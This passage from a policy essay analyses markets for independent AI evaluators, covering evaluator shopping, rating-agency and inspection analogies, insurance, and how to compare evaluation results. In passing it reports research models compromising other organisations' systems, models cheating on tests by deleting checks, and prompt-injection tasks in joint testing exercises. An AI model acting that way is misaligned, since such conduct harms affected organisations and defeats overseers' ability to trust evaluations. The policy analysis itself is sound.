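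A might not have the capacity to serve every developer. Read literally, section 5(b) would start the time period for all developers once A could take a single client. If six developers each needed a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, A would need 36 people, about as many as METR's entire staff. Section 5 has no exception for a developer that looks for an IVO and can't find one, although the attorney general could decide not to seek a penalty.

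A's advantage could outlast the four months. By the time B opened, A would know its clients' systems and have earlier results to compare with new ones. In Arthur's model, this is how an early lead becomes lock-in. Developers could switch to B, but they would lose A's experience with their systems.

Some features of the bill would weaken such a monopoly. A could subcontract parts of an assessment, so a specialist such as SecureBio could work on biological risks without a licence of its own. The subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on competence and conflicts of interest, and A would choose whether to hire it. The under secretary could also order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, but if A were the only licensee, it might end up reproducing its own work.

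Congress would probably get some warning, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry. The first report would be due a year after enactment (March 1, 2028 in the example), ten months before developers needed an IVO. But the office's recommendations need only cover IVOs' independence from the AI industry, so it could describe a monopoly without having to propose a remedy.

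A small change to section 5(b) would fix most of this. Congress could start the one-year period when the under secretary grants a second licence, provided that the licensed IVOs together have room for every very large developer. To keep a shortage of good applicants from postponing oversight indefinitely, the duty could begin no later than two years after the first licence. In the example, developers would have until January 1, 2030, including eight months to choose between A and B. The drawback is that the largest developers could go a year without a licensed evaluator.

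## Does competition make evaluators lenient?

Suppose that two licensed evaluators each miss a dangerous flaw in an AI model 20% of the time, independently of each other. If the model must pass both evaluations, the flaw gets through only when both miss it, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the developer may hire both and show only the more favorable result, the flaw gets through when either evaluator misses it, which happens 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Compared with using a single evaluator, adding a second can cut the chance that the flaw gets through to a fifth or nearly double it, depending on which results count.

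In practice, two evaluators with similar tests often miss the same flaws. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, each evaluator misses 60% of the flaws that the other missed, instead of 20%, and a flaw gets past both 12% of the time. The table also shows how often each rule blocks a safe model, assuming each evaluator independently and wrongly flags 10% of safe models.

| Rule | Flaw gets through, independent errors | Flaw gets through, correlation of 0.5 | Safe model blocked |
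|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One evaluator | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Model must pass both | 4% | 12% | 19% |
| Developer shows the better result | 36% | 28% | 1% |

The last column shows why even a developer with a safe model might want a second opinion, so asking for one doesn't prove bad faith.

Both evaluators in this example are honest and equally strict. The harm comes entirely from the developer choosing between them, and it grows with the number of evaluators. If the developer can choose from five, the flaw gets through 67% of the time. Competition would do more harm if evaluators also lowered their standards to win clients, as critics of credit rating agencies say those agencies did.

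### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The borrower usually chooses and pays the agency, and investors use the rating for free. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to recognise certain agencies so that it could use their ratings in its capital rules for brokers. Like OSHA, it used the phrase "nationally recognized" without defining it. SEC staff decided case by case which agencies qualified, and by 2000 mergers had left only Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. In 2006 Congress replaced this practice with a registration system with published criteria, hoping that more competition would improve ratings.

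In a 2012 model by the economists Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, two credit rating agencies can serve the market worse than one. Agencies can understate risk to win business, borrowers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors trust ratings without question. A borrower that gets a poor rating from one agency can buy a better one from another, and trusting investors then pay too much for its bonds. An AI developer's customer would be in the same position as those investors if it read one favourable evaluation without asking how many others the developer had commissioned.

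The best-known test of the idea is Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), which studies Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P rather than the 2006 reform. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely by industry. Between the first and second halves of the study period, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare the incumbents' ratings across industries where competition had increased by different amounts.

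Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had gained more of the market, and those ratings matched bond prices less well. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

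These results are hard to explain by borrowers switching from a strict agency to a lenient one, because Moody's and S&P also rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. Accounting figures predicted defaults as well as before, so defaults had not become harder to predict. One explanation Becker and Milbourn offer, which resembles Strausz's, is that competition reduced the future profits that had made accuracy worthwhile.

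However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth and attributed the apparent ratings inflation to unobserved differences between industries, not to competition. Credit ratings are therefore weaker evidence against competition than the ratio of 7.7 to 2.2 suggests.

Fitch's rise also changed how investors combined ratings. Until July 2005, the widely used Lehman bond index classified a bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings. It then added Fitch and used the middle of the three. In the opening example, the same change raises the chance that a flaw is missed from 4%, when a model must pass both evaluators, to 10.4%, when it must pass at least two of three. It also cuts false alarms from 19% to 2.8%. A government that adds a third evaluator for the same job needs to decide how to combine the three results, or it may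 loosen its standard by accident.

Like rating agencies, whose feedback is slow because defaults are rare and may come years after a rating, AI evaluators learn slowly whether their judgments were right. But Moody's, which earned nearly $2.3 billion in 2007, could have survived losing almost any borrower, while an AI evaluator with two frontier clients could not easily do without either.

### Car inspections

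Research on car inspections uses a much larger sample. New York licenses garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicle emissions, and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and compared cars of the same make, model, age and mileage.

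Each additional competitor raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Since about 7% of cars failed, one more competitor meant that roughly one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The effect got smaller with each competitor but remained positive up to the sixth. Facilities less than a year old were the most likely to become lenient in response to competition, perhaps because they had few regular customers and couldn't attract new ones with a lower price.

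The pressure seems to come from customers who can leave. The 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when there were more other facilities nearby. Competition also had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. This complicates the case for Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, which relies on easy switching to make private regulators improve, because easy switching also makes a client's threat to leave more credible.

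Garages make little money from the test itself. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee could expect to spend more than $2,200 a year on servicing and repairs, typically half of it gross margin. Passing the car therefore helps keep a customer worth far more than the $27 test fee. Accenture has a similar reason to please Anthropic, because its evaluation fee may matter less than the rest of their joint business.

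Competition from nearby garages accounts for only a small part of the dishonesty. Bennett and colleagues summarise earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed an older kind of test. But the New York study probably understates the total effect of competition, since a garage with no competitor within two blocks may still have dozens across town.

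Chile has tried giving inspectors local monopolies. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, found that misreporting began in Chile as soon as inspectors had to compete. Giving each market to one inspector lowered approval rates and permanently reduced emissions, without making the service worse. Inspection companies could still compete beforehand for the right to serve a market. In an April draft, Barahona and colleagues describe the incentive to misreport as a coordination problem that only a single inspector can solve. An inspector that became strict on its own would presumably lose customers to laxer ones.

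This is the best evidence for exclusive standing, though it has limits. An earlier Chilean thesis, *Delegating environmental enforcement to private agents* (2024), found that competition shortened inspection times, and warned that even an inspector without competitors may enforce the rules less strictly than society would want. There is also little American experience to compare with Chile's. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder surveyed state websites and found that 27 states used several private firms, 11 ran their own facilities and only one licensed a private monopoly.

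A sole AI evaluator would also be in a much weaker position with its clients than a Chilean inspector. Each driver is a tiny part of an inspector's business, has to have the test, and can't negotiate which pollutants the inspector measures. A frontier developer in 2026 might provide a sixth of a sole evaluator's frontier work, and it could negotiate the scope of the evaluation or refuse it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

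An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat made auditors more honest without giving one auditor a monopoly. Certain polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories in the experiment's control group reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost up to about 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

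Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement. They randomly divided 473 factories into a control group, which kept the old system, and a treatment group with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
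- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

In the control group, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. This figure was 23 percentage points, or about 80%, lower in the treatment group. The more accurate reports led treatment factories to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

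Nine audit firms worked in both groups in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more honestly in the treatment group, so the result didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. It also didn't require a monopoly, since 18 firms worked in the treatment group in the first year and 27 in the second.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues think the parts reinforce one another. If nobody checked the readings, a factory could undermine higher official pay with a bribe. And if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks.

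Checking would be harder in AI evaluation. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and take the same measurement again. A second team could rerun a fifth of the tasks in a software test, but it couldn't so easily repeat METR's judgement about whether Anthropic's models are speeding up research. The number of evaluations is also small. If six developers each release four models a year, checking a fifth of the releases would cover about five, so it would be better to check a fifth of the tasks in every evaluation than all the tasks in a fifth of the evaluations.

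Random assignment would also be less random for AI. Gujarat had dozens of firms that could all do the same work, but an AI lottery would have to exclude evaluators that lacked the right expertise or had ties to the developer, which might leave only one. Even then, a government could choose that evaluator and forbid the developer to dismiss it. The Gujarat auditors could also measure pollution themselves, while AI evaluators rely on developers for internal records, so assignment would need to include a legal right of access to those records.

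Some research suggests that rating agencies are more lenient with clients that bring them more business. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which the economists Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. If AI evaluators respond in the same way, the pressure to be lenient will be strongest when they evaluate the largest developers, which probably also have the most dangerous models.

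### Paying evaluators to stay vigilant

The bonuses in Gujarat rewarded accuracy. A simpler scheme would pay an evaluator for each unsafe developer it catches. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of private regulators and AI companies to show why such a bounty could fail in a regulatory market.

Each regulator first decides whether to be thorough or careless. Being thorough costs 1 unit for each company regulated and, in the main example, gives the regulator a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. Being careless costs nothing but gives it no chance of catching one. Companies see the regulator's choice before they decide how to behave. In the most important case, they act safely under a thorough regulator and unsafely under a careless one.

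Bova and colleagues compare the bounty with what they call a vigilant incentive. Under the vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back if the regulator fails to catch unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, regulators earn the following from each company:

| Scheme | Thorough regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1.0 | 0 |
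| Payment withdrawn after a missed problem | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a thorough regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it spent. Regulators learn to be careless, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a thorough regulator still collects nothing. Under the vigilant incentive, a thorough regulator keeps its payment when nothing goes wrong, so deterrence becomes profitable.

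The scheme assumes that the government can find out what a careless regulator missed. Suppose the payment is *g* and the government finds a fraction *d* of missed problems. A thorough regulator earns *g* − 1, and a careless one keeps *g*(1 − *d*) on average, so being thorough pays only if *gd* is greater than 1. A payment of 1.2 works only if the government finds at least 84% of missed problems. If it finds 30%, the payment has to exceed 3.3. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need its own monitoring and knowledge of cutting-edge AI. Planted faults could help with this.

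The model also leaves out evaluator shopping. It matches companies with regulators, so a company can't leave a thorough regulator for a careless one. Bova and colleagues expect that companies in a real market would pay more to regulators they thought would be favourable. The government's payment would then have to outweigh those fees as well as the cost of good work. The model doesn't include a few dominant clients either. Its simulations use 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which gradually copy the strategies that earn their peers the most.

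Regulators in this model can also be too strict. When the risk is low, thorough regulators can slow down companies that society would prefer to let move faster. A government that regulated directly would prevent more unsafe behaviour than the market would, but it would also overregulate more. Part of the paper's case for the market is that its regulators stop investing where their work has no effect. That advantage matters less if the harm to outsiders is large, as in a catastrophe.

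### Making insurers pay for leniency

LawAI's alternative to letting developers hire their own evaluators is compulsory liability insurance. This would discourage leniency because an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. An insurer covering that damage must charge at least $10 million a year to meet its average payout. If it charges $10 million but has overlooked a flaw that raises the chance to 3%, its average payout is $30 million and it loses an average of $20 million a year. The insurer therefore has a reason to pay for a careful evaluation, whereas an evaluator hired by the developer might lose its client by reporting the flaw.

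Insurance could also encourage safety work that benefits several developers. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) illustrates this elsewhere with fire insurance. A fireproof house also protects its neighbours, but its owner doesn't profit from that protection and so may spend too little on fireproofing. An insurer that covers the whole street does profit from it, and one that covered most frontier developers might similarly pay for better tests that all of them could use.

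Developers could still shop for insurers. If five insurers estimated the same risk, the lowest premium would probably come from the one that had underestimated it most. That insurer would eventually lose money on its mistake, but when losses are rare, that could take decades. The insurance requirement would also have to set a minimum amount of cover, or developers could buy very little.

Insurers also may not sell the cover. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Cyber insurers learned to price risk without doing much to reduce it, and AI insurers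 could do the same.

### Losses too large to insure

An insurer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an insurer with $5 billion covers a developer that has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. Society's average loss is $5 billion a year, but the insurer's is at most $50 million. The insurer therefore has a reason to care about only a hundredth of society's average loss.

Catastrophe bonds could provide more money. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, a developer would pay regular interest to investors, who would lose the money they put up if a defined disaster occurred. A separate legal entity would hold that money from the start, so it would be available when needed. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a licence. But the bonds would cover losses only up to their value, and investors would still need an evaluator to tell them how likely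 the disaster was.

Trout (2024) proposes that government insure the risks that private insurers can't. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to join and pay fees based on their risk. Trout prefers this to government support for private insurers because it would let government influence developers directly. But Trout concedes that the financial incentive fails for existential risks, since a government couldn't pay for those either. Setting the fees would also require evaluators to measure each developer's risk, though the government could choose those evaluators.

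Other proposals are meant to take advantage of the small number of developers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests tying each developer's finances to the catastrophic failures of its peers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. If six developers shared a $12 billion loss equally, each would pay $2 billion, so each would want the others to have strict evaluators. But all six might agree on weak standards to save money, and some might use the reviews to slow down a rival or learn its secrets.

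### Choosing the remedy

Disclosure is the most direct way to prevent a developer from showing only its better result. If developers had to announce every evaluation before it began and publish the outcome, readers would see the failure as well as the pass. They could then take a flaw seriously if either evaluator found it, which would reduce the 36% in the opening example to 4%. Without the advance announcement, a developer could quietly abandon an evaluation that was going badly, as METR's joint exercise in early 2026 allowed.

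Disclosure would not stop a developer from hiring a single evaluator that it already knew to be lenient, just as a New York driver can go straight to a lenient garage and be tested only once. Assignment deals with that problem because the developer can't choose the evaluator, and the Gujarat experiment gives it better support than any other remedy has. Requiring disclosure as well would be sensible, because otherwise a developer could publicise a favourable private evaluation and keep quiet about others.

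Pooled funding makes an evaluator's income depend less on one client's approval. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that developers would pay into, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the first contributors. But if the forum controlled the fund, its members, the leading developers, could jointly cut funding for an evaluator they all disliked. A compulsory levy under an independent board would be safer. Even then, a pool wouldn't achieve much if each developer could still pick its evaluator.

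The timing of payment also matters. In 2008 the three main rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge borrowers upfront, after criticism that part of their fees depended on a favourable rating. An agency paid upfront earns nothing extra for a particular favourable rating, but it can still hope that leniency will get it hired again.

Rotating evaluators looks like a weak safeguard on its own. Before the experiment, Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years with the same factory, and could decertify firms for false reports. The audits were still unreliable because the factory chose the next auditor. In frontier AI, a developer could rotate among two or three evaluators that all hoped to be rehired. Each new evaluator would also need time to learn how the company worked. Rotation may be more useful for the staff of an embedded evaluator, whose leniency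 is more likely to come from friendships with the developer's employees than from hope of another contract.

The law could also make evaluators liable for what they miss. This would give a large firm such as Accenture something to lose, but METR's $71 million would cover only a tiny part of a catastrophe. The threat of lawsuits could also keep small evaluators out of the market. A narrower rule could make evaluators liable only for lying or skipping promised tests, which a court can judge more easily than whether an evaluator should have foreseen a new danger.

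### A single evaluator paid by its clients

A single evaluator would prevent evaluator shopping without any of these remedies. In September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks grew out of a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers.

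If developers paid for and governed such a body, they could still influence how strict it was by limiting its budget, its time with each model or the subjects it covered. A narrow scope can make even a compulsory audit ineffective. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which required audits but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

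A monopolist may also prefer to be less accurate, even if nobody bribes it. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, model a market in which certification is voluntary and sellers pay a fixed fee in advance, so the certifier earns more when more sellers apply. Sellers of good products want an accurate certifier, but sellers of bad ones apply only if they have a reasonable chance of being certified. The certifier earns most when it attracts some of both, so a certifier known for great accuracy may deliberately become less accurate.

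In the model, the effect of a second certifier depends on how many certificates each seller can get. If sellers can use only one certifier, competition encourages accuracy. Good sellers go to the more accurate certifier, and bad sellers have to follow because buyers ignore a certificate that no good seller holds. If sellers can use both, the certifiers share the same customers, and each becomes less accurate than a monopolist would be.

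As a rough illustration, suppose bad sellers apply only if they have at least a 40% chance of passing. A single certifier can catch up to 60% of them without deterring any from applying. If sellers must pass two independent certifiers, each can catch only about 37%, because a bad seller's chance of passing both is then 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%. The second certifier therefore adds cost without catching more bad sellers.

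This is a reason to be wary of simply giving every developer two evaluators, as the opening example seemed to favour, but mainly when developers can decline to be evaluated. If the law required every frontier developer to pass both evaluations, and someone other than the developers chose the evaluators, leniency would no longer bring in more clients. Nor would it for a sole evaluator whose evaluation was compulsory, though that evaluator would still miss the flaw 20% of the time. If evaluation were voluntary, a sole evaluator would have to keep its few clients willing to return, and no second evaluator would notice if its standards slipped.

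## When can one evaluator's result replace another's?

A second evaluator can reveal that the first has become lenient only if their results are comparable. Suppose evaluator A gives a model 62% on a test of hacking skill and evaluator B gives it 50%. A or B may have been careless, but B may also have tested an earlier version of the model or measured something slightly different. The 12-point gap isn't evidence against either evaluator until somebody rules out these differences in testing.

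Two evaluators provide the same service, so that a developer or regulator could replace one with the other, when six conditions hold.

| Condition | One way it can fail |
|---|---|
| Both measure the same defined quantity | A counts a task as solved if the model succeeds once in ten attempts, while B takes the average |
| Both test the same model version with the same settings | B gets a compressed copy of the model |
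| Both have equal access and time | A reads internal records, while B can only send the model questions |
| Both have test tools that work | A missing file makes some of B's tasks harder |
| Both report their uncertainty | A doesn't mention that its 62% comes from 25 tasks |
| They have an agreed way to settle disagreements | Each publishes its own score, and the developer quotes the one it prefers |

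The first row can make a large difference. A model that solves each task half the time scores 50% on average but has a 99.9% chance of solving any given task at least once in ten attempts. Both figures are correct, and a careless reader could take either as the model's "success rate".

A matching model name is not enough to meet the second condition. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for third-party evaluators. The guide warns that companies hosting the same model may serve versions with materially different abilities. It tells evaluators to record the model version, the host, the exact test code and all relevant settings.

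However, identical settings are not always desirable, because each model may need its own instructions to perform as well as it can. Under the guide, evaluators should mark answers the same way every time but have more freedom in how they obtain them.

### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

A model's score can depend heavily on how the test is set up. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, and scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. These figures come from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If two evaluators had published the scores separately, readers might have concluded that one of the evaluators was incompetent.

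The set-up can also change which model appears to be ahead. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. That is almost 9 points above Astra's score on the same set-up, but comparing it with Astra's 100% on a different set-up would put Astra 21 points ahead.

A customer choosing between the two models would want the standard scores, or at least scores from set-ups adapted equally well to each. A government worried about dangerous abilities should care more about the higher score, because a genuine success proves the model has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the evaluator didn't know how to get the model to perform at its best. The evaluator would first have to rule out cheating, such as finding the answers online or deleting the checks a program was supposed to pass.

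### How testing laboratories compare results

Laboratories that test water, steel or blood check their results through proficiency testing. An organiser sends each laboratory a sample of the same material, such as water containing a known amount of lead. The laboratories measure it with their usual methods and report their results without seeing one another's. Accreditation bodies use these results to help judge whether a laboratory is competent. ISO/IEC 17043 is the international standard for organisations that run these comparisons.

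One common measure of agreement is the E_n score. If two laboratories report results x₁ and x₂, with expanded uncertainties U₁ and U₂, then

E_n = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

An expanded uncertainty is the figure after the "±", usually chosen so that the range has about a 95% chance of containing the true value. The results agree if E_n is between −1 and 1. In a proficiency test, the second result is normally the organiser's reference value.

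Suppose A reports 62 ± 6 and B reports 50 ± 7. The difference is 12, and the root of 36 + 49 is about 9.2, so E_n is 1.3 and the results disagree. A reader who only compared the ranges might miss this, because A's range (56 to 68) slightly overlaps B's (43 to 57).

An evaluator could exploit this score by reporting a wide uncertainty. If A had reported 62 ± 15, E_n would have been about 0.7, and A would have counted as agreeing with B only because its uncertainty was so wide. A proficiency test for AI evaluators would therefore need to cap the uncertainty they may report.

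Small test suites make it hard to tell whether one evaluator's result can replace another's. METR used 38 tasks to test Claude Mythos 5. For a model that solves about half the tasks, chance variation in which 38 tasks an evaluator writes gives the score an expanded uncertainty of about 16 percentage points. Two evaluators that each wrote 38 tasks could report scores 22 points apart and still agree by this measure, so their agreement would be very weak evidence that their results are interchangeable.

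If both evaluators used the same 38 tasks, the comparison would be much more precise, because any luck in the choice of tasks would affect both scores equally. If repeated runs changed each evaluator's score by no more than about 3 points, a 5-point gap would count as a disagreement. But any fault in the tasks would also affect both evaluators' results, and the comparison would not reveal it.

Even results that agree can lead to opposite decisions. Scores of 62 ± 6 and 57 ± 6 agree, with an E_n of about 0.6. But if a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored 60 or more, the developer would need them under the first evaluator's result but not under the second's. The law could avoid this by requiring the safeguards whenever a score's uncertainty range reached 60.

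### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes have begun to test models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, ran a pilot on one model, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. In a second exercise, the network (2025) examined whether results changed with the language of the test, and how well AI systems marked answers compared with people.

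The third exercise, the largest so far, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran hacking tests on two publicly available models, labelled Model E and Model F. An agent had to find a hidden piece of text in each of 40 difficult tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. The institutes started from a common baseline, with ten attempts at each task and a fixed limit on how much text the agent could process. Each then changed different settings to see what affected the results.

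Many of the changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did removing one of its tools. Doubling the text limit produced almost no extra successes. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, mattered for only one of the models. As the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. (The report lists Model E as the sensitive one in its detailed results, but Model F in its key findings.) Model F had two other settings that limited randomness, which may have made it less sensitive to temperature. Two evaluators that matched the temperature but not those other settings could therefore get different scores.

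The results also depended on the definition of success. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. An evaluator that gave credit for any success in ten attempts would count all of those tasks as solved.

Some of the failures may have been the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or unavailable services, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of the ten attempts to fail. The agents could still have solved most of these tasks another way, so fixing the problems might not have raised the scores by much.

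Marking was less consistent in the other half of the exercise, which Singapore led. It tested whether agents would help with fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests. The participating institutes marked the results in their languages, and two AI models marked them too. Depending on the language, one model's verdicts differed from the human ones on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%.

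The two AI markers were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. In Farsi, one marker's errors were mostly lenient on fraud tasks but more often too strict on leaks. An evaluator therefore couldn't correct for these differences by adding a fixed amount to every score.

Human markers also disagreed, for example about whether an agent acts safely if it sends a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some markers forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others more readily labelled difficult cases as impossible to judge. The institutes partly solved the problem by discussing the ambiguous cases.

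A result can also be consistent but misleading. When ordinary users' tasks contained hidden malicious instructions, both models appeared safer in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected they were worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi. If so, the test measured lack of ability in Farsi as well as safety, and a more capable model might do worse on it.

The exercise identified several things that could make two evaluators disagree, but it didn't measure how often competent evaluators disagree. Measuring that would take a proper proficiency test, in which each institute ran the same baseline alone and submitted its scores before seeing anyone else's. The baseline already exists, so the test should be fairly cheap.

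Submitting scores first would also stop evaluators from adjusting their work towards an expected answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's or other published scores and to investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to detect a badly configured copy of a model, but an evaluator that looked for mistakes only when its results differed from the developer's would gradually come to agree with the developer.

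### Equal access

Many questions about a developer can't be answered by testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. One evaluator's tests of the final model, however good, therefore can't replace another's examination of how the company monitors its agents.

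Outsiders without access can't check an insider's findings either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models had compromised other organisations' systems when Thorsten Holz published *Who checks what AI can do?* in *Science* in August. Holz gave the companies credit for reporting the incidents, but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

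Embedded evaluators may also have unequal access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request. The early assessments fell well short of this. In METR's first one, at Anthropic in March, one person spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring system. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. A team that could do both might have reached a different conclusion without either team making a mistake.

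OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November may have the same problem, since assessors with limited access to different parts of a company can't check one another's work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement did not fulfil chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

Equal access doesn't guarantee comparable results, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Two teams with the same access may spend their time on different questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes focusing evaluators on verifying or disproving the developer's stated safety claims. For example, if a developer claimed that its monitors review 95% of its agents' actions, two evaluators could each check a random sample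 of the logs, then compare their two results using an E_n score.

This would make judgements about safety more like laboratory measurements, but only if developers made claims precise enough to test. Cotra says they don't yet do this in any standardised way. Developers could also choose claims that were easy to prove, so a regulator would have to specify at least some of the claims.

### Reporting and settling disagreements

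On September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, published an open letter about embedding evaluators in AI companies. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks each leading AI company to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and to allow and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's own staff. The more than 100 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations, some of which would gain work from the proposal.

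The letter also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine, a condition Accenture would not meet at Anthropic.

The letter cites the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of how to write down such terms. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1, published in December 2025, as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, adopted it early, as did METR and SecureBio. If evaluators follow the same checklist, readers can more easily tell whether they worked under similar conditions.

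However, two evaluators could both comply with AEF-1 and still have very different ties to the developer. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and is too lenient about friends and family. It also can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, an evaluator's sister works at the company he is evaluating. She offers him a job at four times his salary during the evaluation, and he gives the company a favourable report. If one evaluator has such an offer and the other doesn't, their reports aren't interchangeable, even if their test methods match.

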